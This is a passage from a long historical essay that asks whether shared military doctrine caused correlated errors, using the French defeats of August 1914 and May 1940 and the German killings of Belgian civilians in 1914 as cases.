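| 200,000 | Out of action for any reason | 20–23 August, all five armies | Theatrum Belli |
| Nearly 80,000 | Killed | 13–30 August, all fronts | Goya |
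| Over 300,000 | Killed, wounded and captured | All of August | Sanders |

Beckett's figure for casualties is probably the number of deaths that day. It seems too low to include all the casualties on a front where more than 7,000 men died in one place, and another count gives about 42,500 casualties for the Ardennes from 21 to 23 August. The figure of 200,000 would mean that up to two thirds of the month's losses came in four days. That is a large share, but Goya's total implies that a third of the men killed in the second half of August died on the 22nd alone.

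### Rossignol

On 22 August the 1st Colonial Corps, part of the Fourth Army, marched towards Rossignol, a Belgian village at the southern edge of a forest in the Ardennes. The French army regarded the corps as an elite force. Joffre had ordered his troops in the Ardennes to attack the enemy wherever they met him. The leading division crossed the river Semois, passed through the village and followed a single road into the forest.

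Near Rossignol, a French colonial division ran into infantry of the German VI Corps. The colonial troops made several bayonet charges against riflemen and machine guns they could hardly see. Their artillery stood in column on the road behind them, with no room to deploy. A second German division came up from the east and brought the road and the bridge under fire, so the French could neither withdraw nor receive help. By evening the Germans had destroyed the French division. If more than 7,000 French soldiers died there, they made up about a quarter of all the French killed that day.

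The bayonet attacks fit the usual account. Officers with Grandmaison's idea of security would push into a forest without knowing what was in it, and would answer an unexpected enemy by charging him. But the division was also following an order to go there and attack, from a high command that had misjudged what was in front of it. The neighbouring corps, which should have covered the division's right, was late. Theatrum Belli traces part of the trouble to the French peacetime habit of sleeping in houses. Units lost time each morning collecting their men, whereas German soldiers had learned to sleep on the battlefield and were already in position.

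### The case against the doctrine

Rossignol was one of many such fights. Nine French corps went into the Ardennes, and each fought its own battle on the same day with little help from its neighbours. The Germans prevailed. The French armies in Lorraine and near Charleroi also lost, though they had different commanders, ground and opponents. Edward Spears, a British liaison officer with the French, remembered brave men running across the open to the sound of drums and bugles. Sanders concludes that the soldiers fought exactly as they had trained and attacked without regard for the enemy's situation.

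If this is right, correlated error affected the whole French army. Nobody could repair the damage, because Joffre had sent all five field armies forward and kept none in reserve.

The nine corps defeats in the Ardennes in one day are consistent with either a shared blind spot, which makes units fail on the same occasions, or general weakness, which makes each of them fail often. If each corps had an even chance of winning, independently of the others, all nine would lose about once in 500 tries, which would suggest that the results were linked. But if each corps had only one chance in five, all nine would lose about 13% of the time with no link between them. To distinguish the two explanations, a historian has to look at what the corps did.

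### The Germans had much the same doctrine

House (2012), in *The Battle of the Ardennes 22 August 1914*, compared the French and German armies and traced what happened on the battlefield to each army's peacetime preparations. He later turned this thesis into a book. Roberts, a retired Australian brigadier, writes in *Book Review* that House found the two armies' tactical doctrines remarkably similar. House also thinks that later writers distorted Grandmaison's views, and that Grandmaison's ideas arrived too late to take root.

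Theatrum Belli compares the German infantry regulation of 1906 with the French ones of 1904 and 1913. The drafters on both sides praised the attack and wanted officers to press it whatever the cost, but they also warned about the destructive power of modern weapons and gave similar advice about using the ground and working with the artillery. Marril (2014), in *L'offensive à outrance*, holds that all the great military powers shared the doctrine in 1914, which fits what Van Evera collected from generals in half a dozen countries.

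German behaviour fits it too. On 25 August the III Bavarian Corps attacked French positions near Nancy in closed ranks, with flags flying and colonels in front with drawn sabres. It had no contact with its own artillery. French gunners fired up to fifteen rounds a minute into it, and its commander, Ludwig von Gebsattel, wrote that by evening his corps was "ruined". A staff officer with the Bavarian army group complained in his notes that the German command was attacking senselessly. (The Germans had other errors in common that month, among them the belief in civilian snipers that led them to shoot Belgian villagers.)

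A doctrine that both armies held may explain why both lost so many men, but it cannot explain why one of them won. The Germans had about 14,000 casualties of their own in the Ardennes. If the shared doctrine was a cause of the losses on both sides, European officers in general underestimated firepower, and someone who studied only the French army would mistake this for a French failing.

House's two main examples count more directly against the usual account, because in both the generals failed by attacking too little, which is hard to blame on a doctrine of attacking at any price. At Neufchâteau the French XII Corps outnumbered the Germans by as much as six to one in places, but its commander, Pierre Roques, failed to use the advantage. At Maissin the XI Corps had a chance to turn the flank of the German Fourth Army, with only three regiments in its way, but did not press the attack. House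 thinks either corps could have won a victory that changed the campaign.

However, House's comparison of doctrine would be weaker evidence if French officers had ignored their regulations and followed someone else's teaching, as Castelnau, the defeated commander at Morhange, believed they had.

### Regulations that officers could ignore

Castelnau's papers describe an army with too many doctrines. The French regulations required officers to follow them only as far as they could, which in practice made them optional. The army also rewrote them so often that officers had little reason to learn the latest version. Meanwhile, staff college professors and many military writers glorified the attack in terms that went far beyond the official texts. According to Theatrum Belli, officers were lost between this literature and rules they had neither the time nor the wish to read. The preface to the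 1913 regulation made things worse by describing battle as a moral struggle in which the firmer will wins, whatever the losses. The rest of the regulation was fairly moderate, but officers remembered the preface.

After the manoeuvres of 1910, Castelnau wrote of a "lamentable incoherence" in tactical doctrines. In a 1911 lecture at the army's new centre for senior officers, he argued that everybody should share one doctrine, as in Germany, and that it should be the field service regulation of 1904. The army had been training officers on those lines since 1895, he said, and no article or book could replace such habits.

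Knox thought that the French army already had a common doctrine. Castelnau, who knew the army from the inside, disagreed. He is not a neutral witness, since he lost at Morhange and had been Joffre's deputy while Plan XVII was in preparation, and Theatrum Belli takes his side. But other sources agree that the dispute was still open. Cosson writes that in 1914 the success of the offensive theories was still disputed and not definitive. The theorists whom the staff college supported included both Foch and Philippe Pétain, a colonel with more practical views about war. The Musée du Génie's *Evolution de l'armée de terre* also describes the doctrine as contested up to its adoption in 1913.

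The historian Douglas Porch goes further and blames the army's failure to work as an institution. Bond's (1982) review of Porch's book, both titled *The March To The Marne*, describes Porch's disagreement with earlier historians, who thought that professional officers, resentful after the Dreyfus affair, had imposed the all-out offensive on an army that should have relied on reservists and defence. Porch rejects this account, which is close to Snyder's explanation of French doctrine. He and Snyder disagree about whether the professional officers were strong enough to impose anything. If the army could not get its colonels to follow a regulation, it is hard to see how it could have got them all to follow Grandmaison within three years.

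This objection still allows a looser version of the usual account, in which officers could disagree about how to attack and still all feel that waiting was shameful. Lieutenant-Colonel Montaigne published articles and books that praised voluntary death as a model for French soldiers, and on the day war broke out a cadet at the Saint-Cyr academy swore to make his first assault in white gloves and a plumed shako. Cosson finds that such ideas did resonate in the barracks. They gave officers a common impulse, but a captain could not tell from them what his neighbour would do, so they could make units fail alike without helping them act together.

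### Training

House found that the French and German armies differed most in training, especially that of commanders. According to Theatrum Belli, Germany had 22 camps large enough for a whole corps to manoeuvre in, while France had four. Every German unit spent at least three weeks a year in camp, but only a third of French regiments did. Between 1901 and 1911, the French parliament voted only about 72% of the money the army needed for everything except pay.

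The French army used conscripts for barracks chores that the German army paid civilians to do, so a French captain seldom had more than half his company on the training ground. He got used to commanding about 80 quiet men by voice, but in August 1914 he had to lead 300 under shellfire. Until 1909 the annual manoeuvres stopped at noon so that the troops could eat and find their billets. The French Ministry of Defence also describes a chronic shortage of officers and sergeants.

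Individual shooting was another weakness. At Morhange a sergeant, Henri Bleys, wrote in his diary that his nervous men often fired on other Frenchmen but luckily aimed too high to hit many. The infantry also disliked digging. French regulations called for short rushes under covering fire, but soldiers could do this only after long practice had made it automatic, and few French units had practiced enough.

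Theatrum Belli uses the British as a control. On 23 August, the last of the four days, a British force at Mons in Belgium held off a larger German one with fast and accurate rifle fire. Its soldiers were volunteers on long enlistments, and their army had rebuilt its training after Boer farmers with modern rifles shot down its troops in South Africa. The comparison is imperfect because the British were defending the line of a canal and the French had been attacking, so the result may owe as much to the difference between defence and attack as to training. The British also had to retreat the next day. The example does show that officers need not act on their army's doctrine. British generals had advocated the offensive as strongly as French ones, but their men dug in at Mons because the situation and their orders required it.

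### Joffre's plan and the reports he did not use

Plan XVII, the French war plan of 1913–14, covered only how the armies would mobilise and where they would assemble. Many accounts nevertheless treat it as a plan for an all-out offensive, and *Unjustly Accused*, an essay in defence of Foch, describes it as a headlong two-pronged attack into Alsace-Lorraine. Joffre kept any ideas about the fighting in his head. He later said that he had no fixed idea beyond a determination to attack with all his forces together. In February 1914 he told his future army commanders little more than this in a secret directive.

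Three of the five army commanders objected. Castelnau wanted to wait until the size of the German move through Belgium was clear and then counter-attack. He had drafted about fifty pages on this, which he found in late 1915 at the back of a drawer at headquarters. Pierre Ruffey of the Third Army told Joffre that events would not go as he expected, and Joffre answered that this was how he saw them. Lanrezac sent in a note in July 1914, and after the war a member of parliament found it in a pile of files, still sealed. The French army had the well-informed dissenters that March's model relies on, near the top of its hierarchy, but Joffre did not read what they wrote.

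Joffre's plan grew more aggressive in the first weeks of the war. Theatrum Belli attributes this to Henri Berthelot, the staff officer he trusted most. On 16 August Berthelot persuaded Joffre to add attacks by the other three armies to the two already planned. Berthelot assumed that German divisions could march no more than 25 kilometres a day, but they covered up to 45. He also took two corps away from Castelnau because he expected little difficulty in Lorraine.

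French intelligence had broken the German code, and by 12 August it knew how the whole German army was organised. Shortly before Morhange it intercepted messages from several large German units facing Castelnau's Second Army. Charles Dupont, the head of intelligence, reported this, but Berthelot dismissed the report and told people at headquarters that the Second Army had nobody in front of it. The next day, Castelnau's three corps met four German ones. Much of this account comes from Dupont, who thought Berthelot was brilliant but full of false ideas.

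The doctrine may have done some of its damage through the staff rather than the companies. Berthelot withheld reports that might weaken the high command's resolve. Someone taught that armies lose when they believe themselves beaten would have had reason to do so. His filtering misled several armies at once, so their captains could all be surprised in the same way even if they had no blind spots of their own.

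Doctrine also shaped equipment. According to the 1910 artillery regulation, a light, mobile field gun would meet nearly every need, and long range and large calibres were of no use. The French army consequently went to war with an excellent 75-millimetre gun and little modern heavy artillery. Theatrum Belli describes German heavy howitzers silencing French batteries almost as soon as they opened fire. House disagrees about the Ardennes, where he counts more French heavy howitzers than German ones and blames how the French used them. Either way, a belief about mobile warfare had affected what every corps could do, even those whose commanders had never accepted it.

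### What the French units had in common

On 24 August, Joffre explained the defeats to the war minister by saying that his corps had failed to show offensive qualities despite superior numbers. He was blaming his subordinates for the failure of his own plan. The French armies as a whole were not superior in number, though House finds that Joffre did bring stronger forces against a weak point in the Ardennes.

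The fighting in Lorraine tested that explanation within days. After Morhange, Castelnau's army fell back with the Germans in pursuit. His corps commanders distrusted reports from airmen, and one of them, Foch, called the airmen jokers. Castelnau therefore took direct command of all 21 of his aircraft and used them to locate the Germans. He counter-attacked at the Charmes gap around 25 August and beat them. His soldiers had the same regulations and poor training as at Morhange on the 20th, but now the Germans were crossing open ground, the French gunners could see their targets, and Castelnau knew what he was facing.

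So the men and their doctrine cannot fully explain Morhange, and orders and information must have mattered a good deal. But Charmes does not entirely rule out the doctrine as a cause. An army that underestimates the difficulty of attacking prepared positions will not suffer for that mistake while its opponent is attacking. French tactics also began to change within weeks of the first defeats, so Castelnau's officers may already have become more careful.

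Among the things French units shared in August 1914, the plan and the orders are the best-supported causes of their defeats. Every army attacked within four days because Joffre ordered it, over the objections of three of his five army commanders. Poor training is the next best-supported cause. It affected nearly every regiment and hurt the French in defence and movement as well as in attack, so it looks more like a general weakness than a blind spot. French officers did believe in the offensive, but so did the Germans, and the French belief varied from one regiment to the next. It probably caused many deaths in fights such as Rossignol, but there is little evidence that it caused the overall defeat.

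The case is therefore weaker evidence that shared doctrine causes correlated error than one might expect from its fame. A historian would need many French commanders who were free to wait, knew roughly what was ahead of them, and attacked anyway to isolate the effect of doctrine. Few commanders were in that position because Joffre had ordered them to attack the enemy wherever they met him, and the two whom House studied most closely held back.

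## The French methodical battle and the defeat of May 1940

Between the wars the French army got what General Castelnau had asked for in 1911, a single doctrine that its officers actually learned. This was the *methodical battle*, centrally controlled, step-by-step combat built on artillery fire. Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940. Its troops crossed the Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. The campaign lasted six weeks.

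Historians have often blamed the methodical battle for the defeat. Their case is easier to test than the case against the all-out offensive of 1914, because French officers had studied the doctrine for almost twenty years and other French troops used it to stop a German armoured attack that same week.

### A battle run by timetable

The French called the methodical battle the *bataille conduite*, or "conducted" battle. A general preparing an attack first collected guns and shells and drew up a schedule of targets. His infantry then advanced behind the bombardment to a line on the map, often only a kilometre or two ahead, and stopped. Once the units on either side had caught up and the gunners had moved their guns forward and found the range again, the general ordered the next advance. Units moved between these phase lines on strict timetables, according to Small Wars Journal. Tanks moved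 at the infantry's pace. History of War's review of *The Seeds of Disaster*, Robert Doughty's standard account of the doctrine, mentions that French critics objected to some new tanks because they were too fast.

Senior commanders kept control of the artillery. Ng, in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, quotes a 1926 regulation that described giving all the guns to subordinate units as "an abdication of command". Under the 1936 instructions for large units, the high command also set the average speed of an attack, the length of each halt and who could order the troops to move again. André Beaufre, who studied at the staff college in those years, wrote that the doctrine "had reduced everything to a mathematical sum" of troops, ammunition, casualties and time for each kilometre.

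In defence, a division on open ground was supposed to hold a front of six or seven kilometres to a depth of about five. Between 15% and 30% of its infantry manned outposts. Behind them was a main position about two kilometres deep, protected by a river, railway or other obstacle, with a screen of anti-tank guns at the back. If the enemy broke in, the reserves were to move into his path and plug the hole, a manoeuvre the French called *colmatage*, then counterattack once the artillery was ready. French officers expected to have time for this because, according to Weapons and Warfare, a website that reposts military history, breakthroughs in the First World War had always slowed as the attackers tired and ran short of supplies.

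Knox had wanted a common doctrine so that officers could act without asking, but the French army used its own to teach officers to wait for orders. While the telephone lines held, a general could coordinate many half-trained units. If the lines failed, a captain could still predict what his neighbour would do, but the neighbour would probably be waiting too. The army thus accepted the main risk of common training, a shared blind spot, without getting much of the coherence that usually comes with it.

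### Why the army chose it

France lost about 1.3 million men in the First World War, including 27% of its men between 18 and 27, according to Douglas Porch's *Why Did France Fall?* (1990, republished by HistoryNet). Many died in attacks that advanced beyond their artillery support. Births also fell during the war, so the conscript classes that came of age from 1936 to 1940 were little more than half their normal size. A doctrine that relied on heavy artillery fire to limit casualties was therefore appealing.

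The army also had to fight with inexperienced soldiers. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974), traces the cuts in military service from three years to two in 1921, eighteen months in 1923 and one year in 1928, before parliament restored two years in 1935. The high command wanted 150,000 career soldiers, but a 1928 law allowed only 106,000, and the army never reached that number. These soldiers had to train over 200,000 recruits a year. After mobilisation, only about a third of the officers and sergeants in a so-called active infantry regiment would be professionals, and fewer in a reserve regiment. Porch thinks it was logical for the high command not to trust such units to act on their own.

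Politics had the same effect, because many republicans feared that a professional army would threaten the Republic or start a war. In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant-colonel, proposed a force of 100,000 volunteers with six armoured divisions. Doughty argues that de Gaulle, by tying tanks to a professional army, turned a debate about weapons into one about the Republic. The Socialist leader Léon Blum called the idea a "menace to peace". General Maurice Gamelin, the head of the army, also objected, though Porch thinks he favoured armoured divisions and feared that de Gaulle would make them impossible to get. Others doubted that tanks could survive alone. Eugène Debeney, a former chief of staff, predicted in 1935 that an independent armoured offensive would produce a brilliant communiqué and, a few days later, a useless SOS.

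### The "Gospel of the Army"

The French army had constantly rewritten its regulations before 1914, but it kept its main manual, the *Provisional Instructions for the Tactical Employment of Large Units*, in force from 1921 to 1936. Officers called it the "Gospel of the Army". The commission that wrote its replacement acknowledged the progress in tanks, aircraft and transport but concluded that the doctrine of the victors of 1918 should stand. Only five officers dominated the army's most important posts from 1920 to 1940, so the men who revised the doctrine had often helped to write or teach it.

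Gamelin also made disagreement harder. In 1935, during the argument over de Gaulle's book, he ruled that only the general staff could lay down doctrine and that officers needed approval before publishing or lecturing on it. Beaufre remembered that everyone understood the message, and that silence followed until 1940. In March's model, such silence stops a code from improving. Officers with doubts now found it harder to learn who shared them.

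The uniformity had limits, because an officer's idea of a tank battle depended a good deal on his branch. The cavalry built three light mechanised divisions that could scout, screen and move as a unit, much like the German armoured ("panzer") divisions. The infantry controlled the three heavier armoured divisions, which lacked their own scouts and were supposed to break a line at the infantry's pace.

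### Three accounts of the choice

Doughty thinks the French army reasoned carefully from its experience and arrived at a doctrine that made sense in theory. A review of *The Seeds of Disaster* on The Cove, an Australian army website, stresses that he rejects the old view that the army simply refought 1918. He blames the defeat mainly on overcentralised command and rigid tactics.

In *Imagining War*, the political scientist Elizabeth Kier calls it a myth that the lessons of 1914–18 explain the defensive doctrines of the Second World War. She argues that civilians decided how long conscripts would serve, but the army's own culture determined what officers thought such conscripts could do, and French officers thought they could only defend. As we saw, nearly everyone in the French debates before 1914 held the same belief, which supports her view that it predated the First World War. Her argument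 explains the preference for defence better than it explains the timetables, since the French also planned to attack methodically.

Eugenia Kiesling is kinder to the generals. According to *Arming Against Hitler* (2015), a blog post about her book, she argues that they built the best doctrine they could under constraints they did not choose. One constraint was that governments lasted six months on average, so they could hardly begin any long programme.

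The three disagree most about what else France could have done. Kier's account implies that officers with a different outlook could have got bolder tactics out of the same conscripts, while Kiesling's implies that the alternative to a rigid army was an army of reservists improvising badly. Ng's figures suggest that money was not the obstacle by 1940. France had about 3,250 tanks facing Germany, which had about 2,500, but only about 1,000 of the French tanks were in armoured or light mechanised divisions.

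In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, a reply to Kier, Porch (2000) contends that the problem was the French and British armies' failure to carry out their doctrines effectively, not the doctrines themselves.

### The Dyle plan

Gamelin, who commanded all Allied forces in the west, expected a long war in which the Allies would hold out for about two years, build up their strength and then attack. He wanted to meet the Germans in Belgium to keep the fighting away from the factories of northern France. *Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) shows how strongly the prospect of more divisions attracted him. By advancing, he could add 22 Belgian divisions to the Allied side and encourage Britain to send more of its own. By May 1940 he had gathered 151 Allied divisions against 135 German ones.

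Gamelin's plan took the Allies further east each time he revised it. Under the September 1939 version, they were to advance to the river Escaut, while much of the French Seventh Army stayed in reserve near Reims. In November he chose the river Dyle instead, 65 to 95 kilometres further on, and placed the whole Seventh Army in the line. In March 1940 he added the Breda variant, which sent that army into the Netherlands to join ten Dutch divisions. General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the north-eastern front, complained that this stripped him of reserves and that the Germans might strike the French centre. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Dutch was out of the question.

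The centre was the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills with poor roads. The French high command thought an attack through it would need up to two weeks to reach the Meuse. This was reasonable by French methods, since an army would stop at a defended river to bring up its heavy guns. But some French officers saw the danger. In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat ran an exercise in which a force with tanks came through the Ardennes, and the defence collapsed. He estimated that the Germans would need 60 hours to reach the Meuse, and in May 1940 they took 57. His superiors had considered not publishing the results of the exercise, in case they hurt morale.

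Shuster thinks Gamelin lost the campaign at this stage, before tactics mattered. Gamelin had planned only for the German attack he would have made himself. Don Alexander, in a 1974 article on the Breda variant, likewise blamed the disaster on the decision to send the reserve to the far north. When the Germans invaded, Gamelin asked Georges whether he saw any alternative, but there was no other plan.

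### Hannut and Gembloux

The French First Army under General Georges Blanchard had the central task in Belgium, which was to hold the Gembloux gap, a plain about 30 kilometres wide between Wavre and Namur with no large river across it. General René Prioux's cavalry corps, two of the light mechanised divisions, went ahead to Hannut to hold the Germans off while the infantry dug in.

On 12 and 13 May Prioux fought two panzer divisions there, with about 600 armoured vehicles on each side. At the village of Crehen one French squadron lost 11 of its 20 tanks in three hours. Prioux had gone there to gain time, and after doing so he fell back as planned. Chemins de mémoire's *La bataille de la Dyle*, on the French government's remembrance website, puts the German losses at about 160 tanks destroyed or damaged. The French lost about 120, but the Germans kept the battlefield and could repair many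 of their tanks.

At Gembloux, six French infantry divisions now stood on the 30-kilometre front, about five kilometres each, which was denser than the doctrine required. Around midday on 14 May, Moroccan troops at Ernage drove back some 35 German tanks. The main attack came on the 15th, first with artillery and dive bombers, then with tanks and infantry together. The Germans took Ernage and elsewhere broke through as far as the French guns, where French and North African crews fired directly at the tanks at close range. By evening about forty wrecked tanks lay in front of one Moroccan regiment, and the French still held most of their line. The French withdrew the next day because the Germans had broken through the Ninth Army at Dinant, to the south, and threatened to surround them.

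Chemins de mémoire reports that French units lost between 30% and 50% of their strength. Another count gives about 2,000 killed, wounded and missing for the corps in the centre, whose two divisions probably had about 30,000 men. Losses of 30% to 50% can only apply to the regiments that saw the worst fighting.

Jeffery Gunsburg, an American historian who has studied the battle closely, thinks the French doctrine was designed for this kind of fight. French planners expected a massed tank attack to have weaknesses and intended to exploit them with prepared fire, and at Gembloux they did. The Belgians had built hardly any of the defences the French had counted on there, and the tanks came a day before the earliest date the French had planned for. But the attack was the kind the French had trained for, and it came where they expected it.

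### Sedan, 13 to 15 May

The French Second Army under General Charles Huntziger held the Meuse at Sedan. Huntziger relied on the forest, the river and concrete. His sector had 103 bunkers by 10 May, most of them unfinished, with a two-kilometre gap between bunkers near where the Germans would make their main crossing. The 55th Infantry Division, which defended the town, had received 422 mines. Its men were mostly reservists over thirty, and they had spent more time building than training. When a lieutenant ordered target practice with an anti-tank gun in a quarry, his superiors locked him up for fifteen days.

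On 13 May General Heinz Guderian arrived opposite the French with three panzer divisions. He had fewer guns than they did, 141 against 174, but did not wait for more. He asked the German air force to do the work of artillery, and after hours of bombing his infantry crossed the river in rubber boats.

According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, at 7 p.m. General Lafontaine, commander of the 55th Division, had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks available for a counterattack. The Germans on his side of the river were then at their most vulnerable. He issued the order at about four in the morning. During those nine hours, the Germans were hurrying tanks over the Meuse.

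Part of this delay was beyond Lafontaine's control. Communications were faulty and retreating soldiers blocked the roads, so his tanks moved slowly. But he had also learned to seal a breach first and to prepare infantry and artillery together before he attacked, and he was reluctant to send his men in quickly.

His attack began at dawn on 14 May and went well until German tanks arrived. Chemins de mémoire reports that the 7th tank battalion fought for two hours near Bulson and Chéhéry, then retreated with heavy losses. Four other tank battalions were ready to fight, but nobody ordered them in. The 55th Division fell apart. The neighbouring 71st heard rumours of the collapse while its general was out of touch with his troops, and most of it had dissolved by evening without seeing action. Allied bombers attacked the German bridges that day in small groups, and 30 of the 71 British bombers did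 not return.

On the evening of the 13th Huntziger had sent for a stronger force, an armoured division and a motorised one under General Flavigny, an experienced commander of mechanised troops. According to Weapons and Warfare, Huntziger wanted them to attack over the same ground immediately after Lafontaine to exploit any success. Flavigny wanted to attack on the morning of the 14th, but General Brocard, whose armoured division had just arrived and needed fuel, said he could not be ready before the 15th. They settled on the afternoon of the 14th, then fell behind again. Flavigny lost faith in Brocard, called off the attack and told him to scatter his tanks in small groups along a twelve-mile front.

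That same day Guderian turned two of his three divisions west, towards the Channel, and left only one to guard his southern flank. His superior had thought this too risky. The French could have exploited this, but their tanks were now spread out from the river Bar to the village of Stonne. On the 15th they fought hard for Stonne, but collecting and refuelling the rest of the tanks took most of the day, and the major counterattack was reduced to an evening raid by one battalion.

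### What else differed

| | Gembloux, 14–15 May | Sedan, 13–14 May |
|---|---|---|
| French troops | Motorised and North African divisions, among the best in the army | Two divisions of older reservists, with better troops arriving late |
| German attackers | Two panzer divisions, with infantry | Three panzer divisions with about 770 tanks |
| Expectation | Main attack here, within days | No major attack, or at least a week's warning |
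| Air attack | Dive bombers in support of the tanks | Up to 1,470 aircraft available |
| Ground | Open plain with a railway as an obstacle | River with steep banks and unfinished bunkers |
| French task | Hold a line | Hold a line, then retake it in a hurry |

The French held at Gembloux and lost at Sedan with the same doctrine, but nearly everything else differed between the two battles, most obviously the quality of the troops. Ng thinks the decision to leave the Ardennes to third-rate divisions probably did more than any other to lose France the war. Those divisions met the strongest attack of the campaign while some of the best French divisions were in Belgium. If the divisions had been exchanged, the French might well have held Sedan and lost Gembloux with the same doctrine.

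German air attack helps excuse the French defeat at Sedan, because the French army had built its whole system around guns and German aircraft kept them quiet. The terrain does not, since a river under steep hills should be easier to defend than a plain. In *Case Yellow*, Porch (2022) notes that the French also panicked at Bulson, behind the front. Panic spreads by imitation, as did the rumours that emptied the 71st Division, and this can happen among men who share no doctrine.

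The French also had different tasks in the two battles. At Gembloux they showed that the doctrine could stop an attack. At Sedan the Germans were already across the Meuse, and the French had to respond quickly. The defenders at Gembloux never had to close a breach that large, although they did make quick local counterattacks. General Mellier of the Moroccan Division rode between his units on a motorcycle during the fighting and gave orders in person. He worked under the same regulations as Lafontaine, which shows that an officer could learn the methodical battle and still move fast, at least with good troops and on a small scale.

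An explanation of the slowness at Sedan has to consider the condition of the French armoured units as well as doctrine. The army had created Brocard's division only on 20 March, and it had never manoeuvred as a division. It was short of radios and tracked fuel carriers. According to Ng, several French armoured divisions failed in their counterattacks because they were scattered over different railheads and kept running out of fuel.

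### German risks and French headquarters

Karl-Heinz Frieser, a German officer and historian, thinks the victory of 1940 was less inevitable than it looks. In *The Blitzkrieg Legend* he calls the campaign "an operational act of despair" and argues that the Germans worked out a theory of lightning war only after it had succeeded. Porch says that in German war games an attentive enemy could easily block the Ardennes attack. The Germans first planned to go through Belgium, as Gamelin expected. According to Porch, they changed their minds after a German officer carrying the plans landed there by mistake in January 1940. Shuster says that Hitler found the old plan too predictable. French doctrine and Gamelin's plan might have looked good if the Germans had kept to the old one.

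Luck explains only part of the German success. The Germans had watched how the French reacted to alarms during the winter and concluded that the French would move into Belgium. That helped persuade the German high command to attack through the Ardennes instead. Guderian's gamble at Sedan relied on the French responding slowly.

Marc Bloch, one of France's leading historians, saw this slowness as a 53-year-old reserve captain in charge of the First Army's fuel supplies. He wrote *Strange Defeat* in the months after the collapse. An essay also titled *Strange defeat* quotes his complaint that "the metronome at headquarters was always set at too slow a beat". He thought the fighting troops were no better at adjusting to German speed, and that regimental officers often waited too long for orders. He also blamed the gulf between staff and line officers, who rarely changed places and, despite their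 shared doctrine, did not know what the others took for granted.

Bloch was with the First Army, which won at Gembloux, and had no part in the fighting at Sedan. His evidence therefore suggests that headquarters were slow across the army, and that this did the most damage where the Germans had already broken through. But he wrote in anger a few weeks after the defeat, and later historians have relied heavily on him. An article in The New York Review of Books describes his account as still the conventional explanation. If most of them started from Bloch, their agreement with him is less independent than it appears. Robinson, in *Time for a rethink?*, objects to the familiar picture of an army stuck in 1918 and unable to keep up.

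### Doctrine or plan

Much of the joint failure came from one defeat leading to others. The First Army did not make the Second Army's mistake. It held its ground, then had to retreat because the line had broken elsewhere. The armies in Belgium were lost together because Gamelin had sent them all forward on one assumption and kept no reserve behind the sector where it could prove wrong. Training officers in a different doctrine could not have corrected that deployment. If much of the Seventh Army had still been near Reims, about 80 kilometres from Sedan, even a slow French counterattack might have come in time.

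The plan therefore deserves the larger share of the blame. Its flaws came partly from the doctrine, since the staffs who estimated that the Germans would need up to two weeks to reach the Meuse assumed the enemy would fight as the French did. But Prételat, who had the same training, estimated the time to within three hours, and Georges also saw the danger. Gamelin received better advice from his own army than he followed, as Joffre had in 1914.

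Doctrine contributed to the defeat mainly from 13 to 15 May. In those days, unlike in August 1914, some commanders had forces in hand and could decide for themselves when to use them. Lafontaine took nine hours to give an order. Flavigny, in a different corps, gave up an attack and spread his tanks along a line. Both had learned to close the gap and prepare before striking, and they did so while the enemy grew stronger every hour. Their errors were correlated in a way that common training might produce, although bad roads, empty fuel tanks and untried divisions would have slowed officers trained in any doctrine.

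The method could work in other conditions. History of War's reviewer notes that by 1944 the Allies in Normandy were also attacking successfully behind carefully planned bombardments. They had command of the air and headquarters that could react faster. The French version needed time and working telephones, and the enemy could deny the army both. General Maxime Weygand, who replaced Gamelin on 19 May, changed the army's defensive methods before the next German attack in June. French officers could therefore learn a different approach within weeks, but by then the army had lost its best divisions.

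## Evidence from other armies, and the trouble with studying only defeats

Both French defeats involved the same army, and in both the high command's plan probably did more harm than the doctrine. Cases from two other armies help separate these causes. In August 1914, German regiments far apart shot Belgian and French civilians because they believed guerrillas were firing on them. The Israeli army had learned from a great victory to rely on tanks, and in October 1973 it sent them almost alone against Egyptian infantry with anti-tank weapons.

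### German regiments and imaginary guerrillas

Between August and October 1914 the German army deliberately killed 5,521 civilians in Belgium and 906 in France, according to Alan Kramer's encyclopedia article *Atrocities* (2017). It killed ten or more people in each of 129 incidents. The soldiers said they were punishing *francs-tireurs*, civilians who fired on them from hiding. In *German Atrocities, 1914* (2001), which became the standard work, the historians John Horne and Kramer concluded that this guerrilla war was almost entirely a delusion.

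Publishers Weekly's review of *German Atrocities, 1914* summarises the book's account of how the delusion began. Poorly trained troops, shocked by their first battles, came under fire from enemy rearguards or from other Germans shooting wildly, and thought guerrillas were attacking them. Their junior officers made the same mistake and authorised mass shootings when they should have restored order. Rifles had a range of 1,500 metres, so soldiers often could not see who was shooting at them.

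At Dinant, on the Meuse, the Germans killed 674 people, a tenth of the population. In one suburb they had arrested a large group of inhabitants, apparently without harming them, when French soldiers opened fire from the far bank. A battalion commander, Major Schlick, ordered his men to kill the captives. Seventy-seven civilians died, most of them women and children. The soldiers had been guarding these people and knew they could not have fired, so a mistake about the gunfire cannot explain the order. Schlick's men also had to accept that a whole town should be punished for shots fired near it, as German army policy prescribed.

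So many units may have held the same belief because of their training. Kramer writes that it had taught soldiers to expect civilian snipers and punish them ruthlessly. Another entry in 1914-1918-Online, the encyclopedia that published his article, traces the expectation to the war of 1870–71, when French francs-tireurs did ambush German troops. Rumour could also have spread the belief, but *Crimes de guerre* (2012), a review of Horne and Kramer's book in Dokumente/Documents, points out that accounts of similar killings came at the same time from Belgium and from Lorraine, 250 kilometres to the south. News could hardly have travelled between the two so fast.

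Soldiers in both places could still have learned the story from a common source, such as German newspapers or army headquarters. The high command had told its troops to expect civilian resistance. Officers across the invasion zone issued similarly worded orders: "All men capable of bearing arms are to be executed on the spot." Kramer thinks these orders helped cause the killings.

### The challenge to Horne and Kramer

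Two outsiders, the retired teacher Gunter Spraul and the retired art historian Ulrich Keller, have argued that Belgian civilians really did fight an underground war and that their government organised it. Brüll and Warland (2020) describe the dispute. Keller's *Schuldfragen* (2017) relies on a collection of tens of thousands of statements that German judicial authorities took from soldiers between 1920 and 1926. He argues that so many matching statements cannot be based on fantasy.

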